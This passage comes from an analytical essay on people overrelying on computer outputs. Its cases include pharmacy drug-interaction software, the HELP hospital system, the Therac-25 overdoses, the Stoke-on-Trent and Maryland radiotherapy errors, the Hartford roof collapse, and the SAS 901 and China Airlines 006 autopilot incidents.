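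Brint Cooper, who had reposted Platt's message, wanted to compare the program with existing pharmacists rather than the ideal one he thought its critics had in mind. He argued that pharmacists already had a duty to catch harmful drug combinations but could forget them, while a working database would not. He doubted that many pharmacists studied the issues. Too many, in his view, spent their time running shops that sold cosmetics and motor oil, yet customers trusted what they said without question. He added that if the program saved pharmacists time, they could use some of it to study.

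Willey could be right about how pharmacists behave and Cooper could still be right that patients are better off. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pharmacist working alone catches 70 of every 100 dangerous combinations and a program catches 90. If the pharmacist keeps checking as before, and the two make their mistakes independently, only three combinations get past both. If the pharmacist stops checking, ten get through, which is still far fewer than the 30 missed by the pharmacist alone.

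Lamson's point about sparse data could reverse the result. If the program's list covers only 60 of the 100 combinations, a pharmacist who stops checking lets 40 through, ten more than with no computer. The harm therefore depends on how complete the list is, and a pharmacist who saw only the alerts had little way to judge that. Dave Taylor, who moderated the *Computers and Society Digest*, asked how much a computer would have to know before people could safely depend on it, and nobody in the exchange he reprinted had an answer.

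Two more readers wrote about pharmacy systems in the first week of January 1986, according to the contents list in RISKS Forum's *RISKS-1.46* (1986). Platt, Lamson, Willey and Cooper all argued from what they expected to happen, and none of them described a pharmacist who had missed a conflict because of the computer. The exchange is good evidence that people in computing foresaw complacency in 1985, but it is not evidence of how common complacency was among pharmacists.

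### HELP at LDS Hospital

HELP, a system of this kind, was already running in a few hospitals. LDS Hospital and the University of Utah School of Medicine, both in Salt Lake City, developed it, and Control Data Corporation had sold it commercially since 1983. By early 1985 it had helped doctors treat more than 400,000 patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors Tap System for Medical Data*.

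MYCIN required a physician to start a session and answer its questions, whereas HELP worked from the patient's record. Doctors and nurses entered the history, the examination and their notes, while heart monitors and blood analysers supplied readings directly. As new information arrived, the program compared it with its stored medical knowledge and could suggest a test or issue a warning without being asked. Doctors could proceed despite the warnings, which concerned allergies, laboratory results, or conflicts between a new drug and the patient's other drugs.

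Homer Warner, who helped develop HELP and chaired a department at LDS Hospital, told the newspaper that the hospital's physicians followed the computer's advice about 80 percent of the time. "The other 20% of the time the computer isn't accurate," he added. Warner treated this rate of agreement as a rate of accuracy, but the two are the same only if doctors accept all correct advice and reject all wrong advice. By Warner's own account, doctors sometimes had to prescribe a drug despite an alert because no other drug was available, and such an alert could still be correct.

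Suppose that 15 of every 100 pieces of advice were wrong, and that doctors rejected 12 of these, followed the other three, and overrode eight that were correct. They would still have followed 80 and overridden 20. The three are possible cases of overreliance and the eight possible cases of disuse, but neither appears in Warner's figure. To find them, someone who didn't know what the doctors had decided would have had to review the advice they followed.

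Even so, doctors at LDS Hospital overrode the program about one time in five, which is evidence that they did not simply defer to it. The figure is a developer's round number for his own hospital, but it is the only one in the period's medical reports that includes both people who rejected the computer's advice and people who took it.

It could not include the warnings that HELP should have given but did not. Doctors at Arnot-Ogden Memorial in Elmira, New York, another hospital that used HELP, called the system their "safety net", according to the hospital's treasurer, William Ritter. A doctor who relies on the program to catch mistakes may take less care before ordering a drug, and if the program then misses a conflict, there is no alert to override. Ritter also credited HELP with saving about $1.8 million since October 1983, largely through cuts in staff and supplies. If the cuts included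 people who double-checked orders, they removed a safeguard, but the newspaper gave no breakdown.

The critics it interviewed worried about the future. Miles Zaremski, who chaired the American Bar Association's committee on law and medicine, asked how anyone could program all the exceptions to medical rules. Lawrence Brenkus, a physician, thought even the best programs could not perform as well as a doctor. Neither cited a patient whom HELP had harmed, and Neumann's list of hospital problems does not name the system. HELP may have been safe, or its failures may not have become known outside the hospitals that used it.

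### Why there were so few cases

The simplest explanation for the short list is that hardly any physicians had a diagnostic program to follow. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1987), Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits judged that few programs, if any, were actively used as consultants to physicians. William Schwartz had predicted in the same journal in 1970 that computers would act as a powerful extension of the physician's intellect by 2000. In 1987 he and his colleagues still thought this possible by 2000, but not much earlier.

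Schwartz and his colleagues attributed the delay to how the programs reasoned. In a rule-based system such as MYCIN, whoever wrote the rules had to anticipate how each rule would interact with every other, and new rules often interfered with old ones. A second group of programs matched the patient's symptoms against a stored profile of each disease. They often performed impressively, but they performed poorly when a disease took an unusual form, developed over time or altered the signs of another disease. They also could not explain their conclusions, and Schwartz and his colleagues considered it unreasonable for a physician to rely on a program that could not.

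Newer experimental programs reasoned from causes to effects. Such a program could detect that a reported loss of blood was too small to explain a patient's anaemia, and then look for other bleeding or a possible laboratory error. It could therefore check its own information to some extent, which MYCIN could not. But a program that explored every case in such detail was too slow for practical use, even on the fastest computers of the time.

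Schwartz and colleagues thought rule-based programs had succeeded outside medicine partly because errors there, such as a missed fault in a telephone network, are easier to tolerate than a misdiagnosis in a seriously ill patient. In medicine they named only a few limited uses, including interpreting breathing tests. They saw more immediate promise in programs that criticised a physician's plan, since checking a plan is far easier than creating one. HELP's drug alerts were closer to checking plans than to diagnosis, which may be why HELP was in daily use while diagnostic programs were not.

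An earlier review, *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979), similarly reported that most of the 58 tested systems it compared had never gone beyond the experimental stage. Most of the systems covered a narrow range of diseases, and their accuracy varied widely. One study of upper digestive diseases reached 49 percent, while another, limited to Crohn's disease and proctocolitis, reached 100 percent. A program that is wrong half the time would be dangerous on a ward if doctors deferred to it, but in a laboratory it can do little harm and leads to no case reports.

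Legal uncertainty may also have kept the programs out of hospitals. Art Smith predicted in RISKS Forum's *RISKS-1.2* (1985) that they would not come into general use until someone had settled who was to blame for wrong advice. The scarcity of reports is very weak evidence that the programs were safe, because even a program that gives bad advice cannot harm patients if nobody uses it.

Hospitals used the software inside ordinary medical equipment every day. In January 1978 a manufacturer found that 885 of its blood gas analysers, which measure substances such as oxygen in the blood, were defective because their software used calculations that scientists did not accept. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited a Food and Drug Administration report that relying on the device could lead to patients receiving too much or too little medication. Each unit might serve hundreds or even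 thousands of patients.

A doctor who adjusted a dose based on one of these readings was relying on a computer's result, though probably without thinking of it as advice. This was overreliance only if the patient's condition or a second instrument contradicted the number. Records also listed the fault as a product defect, so anyone searching under expert systems or diagnostic aids would miss it.

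Jacky wrote in *Inside RISKS*, a column in the ACM's monthly magazine, that very few postings in the RISKS digest described serious injuries or deaths unequivocally due to faults in computer-controlled systems. The exception he named was a series of accidents with a radiation therapy machine between 1985 and 1987.

### Two reports from Nevada

The sepsis alert at the Henderson hospital, a recent case from the same state as the 1986 entry, is documented more fully, so a reader can judge much more about it. The case is Incident 1374 in the AI Incident Database, and the entry is based on Hilke Schellmann's February 2026 article in Scientific American, *AI enters the exam room*.

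Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years at the hospital, was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. He was still listening to the crew's report when the hospital's computer flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the usual volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

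The story had appeared in the press eleven months earlier, and the Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* has a slightly different version. In that one, the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids. The charge nurse is the person whose conduct might count as overreliance, and the four questions can be put to each report:

| Question | Index entry, 1986 | Henderson accounts, 2025 and 2026 |
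|---|---|---|
| Was the output wrong or misleading? | Yes, the diagnosis was wrong | Probably misleading, because the alert triggered treatment that was risky for this patient |
| Could the person have acted otherwise? | No information | Yes, a physician was within earshot |
| Was contrary evidence at hand in time? | No information | Yes, the catheter was visible and Hart pointed out the danger |
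| Did the person follow the computer because the computer said so? | No information | The two accounts differ |

The first answer for Henderson is only probable because neither account establishes whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was correct, and the danger came from a protocol that prescribed the same fluids for a patient on dialysis. According to Popular Science, many sepsis alerts apply simple fixed rules, such as flagging any patient with abnormal readings on two of four signs, and a broken arm can set one off by raising the heart and breathing rates. The Henderson system may have worked this way, but this is unclear because the database lists its developer as unknown.

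The accounts differ most on the charge nurse's reason. In the *Scientific American* version, the charge nurse insisted on the fluids because of the computer's alert, and so would have been deferring to the machine. In the *Manila Bulletin* version, the instruction was to follow the standard protocol. A nurse might give that instruction after any diagnosis of sepsis, including a physician's, and would then be deferring to a hospital rule. The charge nurse could settle the question, but *Scientific American* told the story from Hart's side, and the hospital declined to discuss the case.

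## Radiotherapy and engineering results accepted without an independent check

Unlike the Henderson charge nurse, an operator of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave her reasons, because lawyers questioned her under oath after injured patients sued. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner used that testimony and the files of American and Canadian regulators to reconstruct six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. They warned that the documents might contain errors and learned little about how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), developed the software.

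### How software replaced the interlocks

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a target and evened out the resulting X-ray beam with a cone-shaped filter. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

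An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits that stopped the beam in such a case. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable. Later, at the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week when new students began practising on it. The centre's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the shutdowns to unusual ways of editing the settings and found a software fault that the Therac-25 shared. The fault, which only caused shutdowns on the Therac-20, killed two patients treated with the Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas.

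AECL's engineers had trusted the software from the start. In a March 1983 safety analysis, they assumed testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining errors out of the calculation. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure. One person had written the program over several years, adapting parts of it from older machines. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when questioned, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

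The hospitals had better grounds for trusting the Therac-25. The machines had been in use since 1983, apparently without incident, and the cancer centre in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its machine before the first accident there.

### Messages that operators learned to pass over

The operator sat at a terminal outside a shielded room. The machine suspended treatment after a serious fault and needed a complete reset. It only paused after a lesser one, and the operator could press P to proceed, up to five times. Many error messages were the word "malfunction" followed by a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention the numbers, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation.

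The machine paused routinely, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the machine's messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. In training she had heard of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

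The dose display was also misleading. The radiation was so concentrated that it overwhelmed the beam detectors, which then registered a low dose. The readings and later estimates below come from Leveson and Turner. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use.

| Accident | What the console showed | Later estimate or measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | No record, because the printout was switched off | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads |
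| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | "H-tilt" and no dose | 13,000 to 17,000 rads |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Not known | Much less than in the 1987 Yakima accident |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | "Malfunction 54" and 6 of 202 units delivered | 16,500 to 25,000 rads |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" | About 25,000 rads when AECL reproduced the fault |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | Only the 7 rads from two earlier test exposures | 8,000 to 10,000 rads |

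In Hamilton the operator pressed P four times, because each time the display showed that the patient had received no dose. In Tyler, on 21 March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and ran through the other entries with the return key. The terminal displayed "verified" and "beam ready". When she started the beam, the machine paused, displaying Malfunction 54 and a dose far below the one prescribed, and she pressed P.

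The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second burst hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door. He died of complications five months later.

The operator's trust in the machine's output was reasonable given what she knew. The output was wrong, and she could have called the hospital's physicist, but she had almost no evidence against it. No manual in the building explained Malfunction 54, and the dose reading suggested that the patient needed more radiation. Her testimony about her training also suggests why she carried on. The centre shares responsibility because it treated him without working monitors, which might have shown her that he was hurt before she pressed P. The people who saw the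 injuries afterwards had much more evidence that something was wrong.

### What the manufacturer told the hospitals

The first patient, in Marietta, felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said this was not possible. Her oncologist at first attributed the reddening to her disease or a normal reaction, and her doctors kept sending her back for treatment on the same machine. About two weeks after the accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching red patch on her back, as though a burn had gone through her.

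When Still asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without the scanning that spreads the beam to a safe strength, the company's engineers told him three days later that it could not. He had a plausible explanation for his patient's obvious burn, but no printout of the treatment and no independent information about the software.

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL could not reproduce the failure, but its engineers suspected a faulty switch that reported the turntable's position. They altered the switches and the related software, and claimed that their hazard analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. Yet the company told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. A consultant hired by the clinic recommended a separate sensor to check the turntable independently of the computer, and Canadian regulators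 asked for one in November 1985. AECL did not install it at that time. The regulators also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to force a full stop, but AECL only cut the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

The claimed improvement misled the staff at Yakima. In December 1985 a patient there developed red stripes on her hip. The staff ruled out chemotherapy as the cause, and when they learned that she slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the stripes. They then wrote to AECL, which replied in February that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the damage. The company gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had modified the Yakima machine five months earlier because of the overdose in Hamilton.

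The staff recorded the cause as unknown. Computing Cases' *Accident Accounts* attributes this partly to AECL's reply and partly to the safety devices it had added. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, after such an improvement in safety, the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned. Few case reports state so clearly why people ruled out a fault, but this statement shows trust in the manufacturer's assurances rather than in anything the computer displayed. Leveson and Turner thought the staff had no reason to pursue the matter, since AECL had told them there were no other incidents.

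AECL gave similar assurances after the first accident in Tyler. Its engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54 in a day of testing, and one of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled that AECL's staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him they knew of no radiation overexposures. The engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none. Hager found the calibration satisfactory, and the centre resumed treatment on 7 April.

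By then AECL knew of the injury in Hamilton, the complaint from Yakima and, from a lawsuit, the burn in Marietta. No single hospital had all this evidence, and AECL had the time and authority to warn its customers. Its engineers may have ruled out an overdose because they trusted the software, as their 1983 analysis suggests. But the lawsuit also gave AECL a motive for denial, and Leveson and Turner found that the company had no procedure for following up accident reports. Some employees who gave assurances may not have known about the earlier cases. AECL's conduct may well be a case of overreliance, but its reasons remain uncertain.

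### The physicist who reproduced the fault

On 11 April, four days after treatment resumed, the same operator in Tyler made the same correction from X-ray to electron for another patient. The machine stopped with Malfunction 54, and she heard a loud noise and the patient's moans over the repaired intercom. The patient, who described "fire" on the side of his face, died three weeks later.

Hager took the machine out of service at once. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and she and Hager repeated it until the message reappeared. They found that the fault depended on typing speed. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program stopped checking for changes early in that time. If the operator corrected the entry and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds, the turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its settings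 for X-rays.

Hager practised until he could type quickly enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. He first measured a dose of about 804 rads, realised that the radiation had overwhelmed his detector, adjusted the method and measured more than 4,000. An AECL engineer rang the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error. Hager explained that the engineer had to type faster, and AECL then measured 25,000 rads on its own machine.

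Hager had not seen the program's code. He relied on the operator's good memory, the error message that appeared when each of the two patients was injured, and the patients' own accounts, which he treated as evidence about the machine. AECL's earlier test had not shown the fault, but that was weak evidence of safety if nobody had typed as fast as an experienced operator during the test.

On 15 April AECL wrote to users, telling them to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor up and to disable its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. In January 1987 a different fault caused the second overdose at Yakima. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command just as this happened, and the beam came on with the turntable in a position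 meant only for a guide light. The patient's burn had stripes like those of the woman treated a year earlier, so the staff reopened her case.

AECL finally agreed to add hardware that could stop an overdose whatever the software did, including an independent check on the turntable. Leveson and Turner listed overconfidence in the software among the causes, along with poor management, weak programming practice and unrealistic estimates of risk. They also thought that blaming a complex accident on any one cause was a serious mistake.

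### A double correction in Stoke-on-Trent

Unlike the Therac-25, whose readings were wrong, the computer at the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in Stoke-on-Trent calculated doses correctly, but staff misapplied its results for nine years. The underdosed patients in MacKenzie's count were treated at this hospital.

The most detailed account of the procedure, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Accident prevention through treatment planning*, does not name the hospital. Until 1982 staff worked out doses by hand, usually for treatments with the radiation source 100 cm from the patient's skin. For other distances they applied a correction factor, following an unwritten procedure. In the autumn of 1982 the hospital began using a computer program to plan treatments. The program made doses much easier to calculate for isocentric treatment, in which the machine rotates around the tumour,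 and the hospital used this treatment more often. The program already applied the correction factor, but the technologists assumed that they still had to apply it themselves, and a hospital physicist agreed.

As a simplified example, suppose a patient's skin is 90 cm from the radiation source instead of 100. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source, so the treatment time must fall to (90/100)², or 81 percent of the standard time. If the program has already made this correction and a technologist makes it again, the time falls to about 66 percent of the standard, and the patient receives 19 percent less than the prescribed dose. The actual shortfalls ranged from 5 to 35 percent.

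An underdose doesn't burn the skin or cause any other recognisable symptom, so staff had no warning from patients' reactions. The discrepancy was discovered in 1991, when the hospital installed a new planning system and its results differed from the old ones. According to The Independent's *Physicist in cancer error is reinstated* (1992), the physicist who made the mistake also found it. An independent inquiry called it an "error of professional judgement", and she returned to her job.

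The inquiry was one of three investigations that a health minister described in Parliament in March 1992 (Hansard, 1992). A government inspector examined the incident under the radiation regulations, and two cancer specialists, Dr Ash and Dr Bates, reviewed the patients' cases. According to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times, *COMPUTER ERROR BLAMED FOR CANCER DEATHS* (1993), the reviewers examined 1,045 cases and thought harm was possible in 492. Of those patients, 401 had died and 91 had suffered a recurrence. Since the reviewers called harm only possible, the IAEA's statement that 492 recurrences "could be attributed to the error" is best read as an upper limit.

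The *Roanoke Times* headline was wrong about the cause. So was The Independent's *pounds 2m for victims of cancer blunder*, a later report on the settlement with 95 victims and relatives, which said a computer had miscalculated the doses. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Towards Safer Radiotherapy* describes an unnamed "Centre B" whose history closely matches Stoke's, although its patient total is slightly higher, at 1,094. It says the underlying cause was a misunderstanding of the program's algorithm, and also mentions too few staff, a lack of training, and the failure to test the planning computer fully before its first use. The College discusses over-reliance on automated procedures elsewhere but does not list it as a factor at Centre B.

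The Stoke case fails the first question of the four-part test because the program's output was correct. Staff would have given the right doses if they had used its figures unchanged. But like the engineers at AECL, they relied on an untested belief about what a program did. Measuring the dose from a planned treatment could have exposed the mistake in 1982.

### An outdated file in Maryland

An accident at a Maryland hospital, also in the IAEA's collection, comes closer to overreliance. In 1987 the hospital replaced the radioactive cobalt source in a treatment machine. A consulting physicist updated the computer's data except for treatments that used trimmer bars, an attachment the oncologist had said the hospital would no longer use. About six months later staff began using the bars again for patients who needed whole-brain radiation. They took the treatment times from the old file, which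 still contained the strength of the old source. Thirty-three patients received 75 percent more radiation than prescribed.

Therapy staff saw reddened skin on several patients over about a year and sometimes raised it with the oncologist, who considered it a normal reaction. When someone told the physicist in October 1988, he found the outdated file. The computed times were wrong, the staff could have asked the physicist to check them, and the reddened skin was evidence of a problem. But because radiotherapy often reddens the skin, the oncologist may have dismissed the signs without thinking about the computer, so the fourth question remains open.

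A similar accident happened later in Panama. In November 2000 doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients. The physicists checked the charts and found nothing abnormal, but nobody questioned the computer's calculations, which had roughly doubled the treatment times for 28 people.

### The Hartford roof

Engineers had met the same problem before computers were common in hospitals. At 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut fell 83 feet during a snowstorm onto an empty arena where about 5,000 people had watched a basketball game a few hours earlier. Hoke (2020), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers, wrote that people often cite the collapse as the archetypal case of overreliance on computer technology.

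The Hartford Civic Center roof was a 300-by-360-foot space frame, a deep grid of steel bars that can cover a large hall with few columns. It rested on four pylons. The engineers chose an unusual design to save money and used a computer analysis to verify that it was safe. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) quotes the investigation that the city commissioned from Lev Zetlin Associates. The computer model included the top and bottom bars and the main diagonals, but left out the intermediate bars that were supposed to brace them. It also applied the roof's weight only at the main joints, although some of the load fell between them. The investigators concluded that a fuller model would have revealed the instability.

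The missing braces mattered because a long, thin bar under compression can buckle, which means it bends sideways and fails. The design called for a brace every 15 feet on the outer top bars, but those bars were braced only every 30 feet. The theoretical load a bar can carry before buckling falls with the square of the length between its braces, so doubling that length cut the load to a quarter. The investigators found that the worst-affected bars were overloaded by 852 percent. The frame also weighed 23 pounds per square foot instead of the 18 the engineers had estimated.

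There were several warnings:

- While the frame was still on the ground, an inspection agency told the engineers that some joints had sagged too much. Nobody acted.
- After jacks had lifted the frame into place, its sag was twice what the computer had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected.
- A subcontractor could not fit the outer panels because the frame was so distorted. The project manager told him to deal with it or take responsibility for the delay.
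- A citizen later complained that the finished roof was visibly sagging. The engineers again assured the city that it was safe.

The roof sagged twice as much as predicted, which is hard to dismiss as an ordinary difference. If the roof behaved as the model assumed, the extra weight of the frame would have increased the sag by about 28 percent, since 23 is 1.28 times 18, leaving most of the excess unexplained. According to Hoke, the engineers pointed out that the computer's calculations contained simplifying assumptions. They used this to explain away the measurement, when they could have taken it as a reason to doubt the calculations showing that the roof was safe.

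This case comes closer to meeting the whole test than any of the medical ones. The analysis was wrong, the engineers had years in which to check it, and repeated measurements contradicted it. Martin and Delatte believe the engineers ignored the warnings because they were confident in the design and in the computer analysis that confirmed it. The reply about theory and reality supports this, but it does not show how much of that confidence came from trust in the computer and how much from trust in their own design. Hoke compares Hartford with other disasters in which people disregarded warnings, including the Quebec Bridge, which first collapsed in 1907, long before engineers had computers. The Hartford engineers might have dismissed the sag even if they had done the calculation by hand.

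Others also failed to check. The construction manager refused to pay for a structural engineer to inspect the work, and the city did not require the outside review that was usual for a project of that size. A second firm agreed that design errors caused the collapse but thought that the bars had twisted before they bent, while a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld at the scoreboard. The design engineers disputed the findings of Lev Zetlin Associates. Whatever the cause, the engineers knew that the sag was twice the prediction.

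### The Colorado River in 1983

Unlike the Hartford engineers, who could measure their roof, managers of the dams on the Colorado River had to decide how much water to release before they knew how much snow would melt. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the large dams, tries to leave enough space in the reservoirs for the spring runoff without wasting water that farms, cities and power stations will need later.

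In 1983, forecasts of runoff into Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, were much too low. Snow fell in the mountains late into the spring, and warm weather and rain then melted it quickly. The lake was already nearly full, and operators had to release so much water that it gouged holes in the dam's spillway tunnels. They also fixed plywood boards to the tops of the spillway gates to hold back more water. The releases flooded land and buildings downstream. People discussing computer risks later cited the flood as a possible failure of data or modelling.

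The forecasts were wrong, and the managers could have released more water earlier, at the risk of a shortage if the runoff turned out to be normal. Before the late storms, managers who followed the forecasts could not have known about the snow to come. By the end of May they had more reason to doubt the earlier figures, but less time to make room in the reservoirs. They might also have held back water without a computer model, because they wanted full reservoirs. The flood is therefore only weak evidence that they deferred to the forecasts.

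### The ozone readings

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen sharply in recent springs. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, but nobody had announced such a loss. A story spread that NASA's software had "rejected" the low readings as errors, and that scientists had missed the ozone hole because they trusted the program.

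NASA's scientists have given a different account. Their software flagged values below 180 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead, as suspect but kept them. Normal values were around 300. In 1984 the scientists noticed that many flagged readings came from Antarctica in October 1983. They compared these readings with figures from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units and seemed to contradict the satellite. The ground figures later proved wrong. When the British paper appeared, the team had already submitted a summary of its findings for a conference in August 1985.

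On this account, the flag correctly marked the readings as unusual, and the scientists investigated them instead of accepting that they were errors, so the story is not an example of people accepting a computer's result without a check. The scientists hesitated because another instrument gave different readings. The software did contribute to the delay, because its designers had based the 180-unit threshold on past measurements, and people have less reason to look promptly at a value flagged as a possible error.

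NASA's account comes from the people whose work was in question, but later events support part of it. After the British announcement, NASA used the satellite's stored measurements to map the ozone hole in earlier years, so the software had not destroyed them.

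## Aviation: accident investigations, pilot surveys and confidential reports

NASA's scientists gave their own account of how they had handled the ozone readings, but airline accidents in the United States are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of the airlines. The NTSB interviews the crew, examines the aircraft and reads its two recorders. One stores measurements such as speed and bank angle, and the other records voices in the cockpit. In two accidents of the mid-1980s, the NTSB named overreliance in its formal statement of the cause.

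In both accidents, a machine controlled part of the flight but gave the pilots no advice. A pilot who leaves an autopilot on differs from a physician who follows MYCIN because the pilot has handed over a task rather than accepted an opinion. The two situations are still comparable because both people can check the machine's result against other evidence and may fail to do so.

### The automatic throttle in New York

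On 28 February 1984 a Scandinavian Airlines System (SAS) DC-10 arriving from Stockholm and Oslo approached Kennedy Airport in drizzle and fog. The cloud base was at 200 feet and the runway was wet. An autothrottle was controlling the engines and was supposed to adjust their power to hold the speed the crew had entered, but the aircraft flew well above that speed.

The DC-10 touched down about 4,700 feet along an 8,400-foot runway, ran off the end and came to rest with its nose partly under water in a tidal channel. All 177 people on board got out, a few with minor injuries.

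In *Runway excursion, Scandinavian Airlines System Flight 901* (1984), the NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's disregard of procedures for monitoring and controlling airspeed, their decision to land when they should have broken off the approach, and "overreliance on the autothrottle speed control system which had a history of recent malfunctions". The airspeed indicators had shown the excess speed throughout the final approach.

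The first three questions of the four-part test are easy to answer. The autothrottle was holding the wrong speed, the crew could have taken over the throttles or gone around for another attempt, and the airspeed indicators contradicted the setting. Because the autothrottle had malfunctioned before, trusting it is harder to justify than trusting the Therac-25 in Tyler before the first accident there. The earlier malfunctions also make the crew's reason harder to guess. They may have expected the system to correct itself, or they may have been looking for the runway and paying little attention to the throttle. The NTSB inferred overreliance from what the crew did, so the answer to the fourth question is only probable.

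The NTSB had investigated a similar accident two years earlier, when a World Airways DC-10 landed too fast at Boston and slid off an icy runway into the harbour. In that case it cited the captain's decision to "accept and maintain" an excessive speed derived from the autothrottle. The wording implies that the captain saw the speed and accepted it, which is closer to taking bad advice than to failing to look.

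In November 1984 the NTSB wrote to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about the New York accident. In the letter, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-123 and -124*, the NTSB asked the FAA to use research on automation and pilot performance to improve training, so that airlines could get the full safety benefit of the equipment. It also wanted pilots to call out how many knots the aircraft was above or below the planned speed. To do this, someone has to read the instrument, regardless of how much the crew trusts the autothrottle.

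### The autopilot over the Pacific

On 19 February 1985, ten hours out of Taipei, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. The autopilot was keeping it level and on course, and a connected computer was adjusting the throttles to hold its speed. This account follows the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

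The aircraft met light turbulence, and its speed began to vary. The computer reduced power on all four engines and then restored it, but the outermost engine on the right did not pick up. Extra thrust on the left tends to swing the nose to the right and make the right wing drop. Pilots correct this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it used the control surfaces on the wings, and the pilots' control wheels turned to the left. It could turn them no further than about 23 degrees. The correction also added drag, which slowed the aircraft further.

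| Time | Bank | Control wheel | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Level | Centred | Three engines begin to recover, and the fourth lags |
| 10:12:42 | 2 to 3° left | About 7° left | The fourth engine flames out |
| 10:13:43 | About 3° left | 22.9° left | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | Level | 22.9° left | The aircraft is rolling slowly to the right |
| 10:14:33 | 23° right | About 22° left | The captain has just switched off the altitude hold |
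| 10:14:50 | 64° right | 20° left, then centred | The captain disconnects the autopilot |

According to his training manual, if an engine failed with the autopilot on, the captain was to add thrust, adjust the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, disconnect the autopilot and finish trimming by hand. Instead, he left the autopilot on at first and never used the rudder. He watched the flight engineer work on the engine, then concentrated on the falling airspeed. He lowered the nose through the autopilot's controls to regain speed, and disconnected the autopilot when that was too slow.

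By then the aircraft was steeply banked, and it rolled onto its back and dived. It fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. Forces of up to five times gravity had torn large pieces off the tail, and two people were seriously injured. The crew told air traffic control "Condition normal now" and set off again for Los Angeles. They diverted to San Francisco after finding that some of the landing gear was down and one hydraulic system was empty.

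Within a couple of minutes, the captain trusted the autopilot for too long and then disbelieved three attitude indicators that correctly showed the aircraft's roll. These instruments show whether the aircraft is banked or pitched. Each pilot had one, and there was a third as a standby. When the horizon line on the captain's instrument swung to vertical, he checked the other two and found that they matched. None displayed a failure flag, yet both pilots concluded that the instruments had malfunctioned. The NTSB found nothing to support this and thought the crew had become disoriented.

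### How much of it was overreliance

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed "over-reliance on the autopilot" as a contributing factor. But in its analysis, the board gave overreliance more weight, calling it causal because the autopilot had hidden the approaching loss of control.

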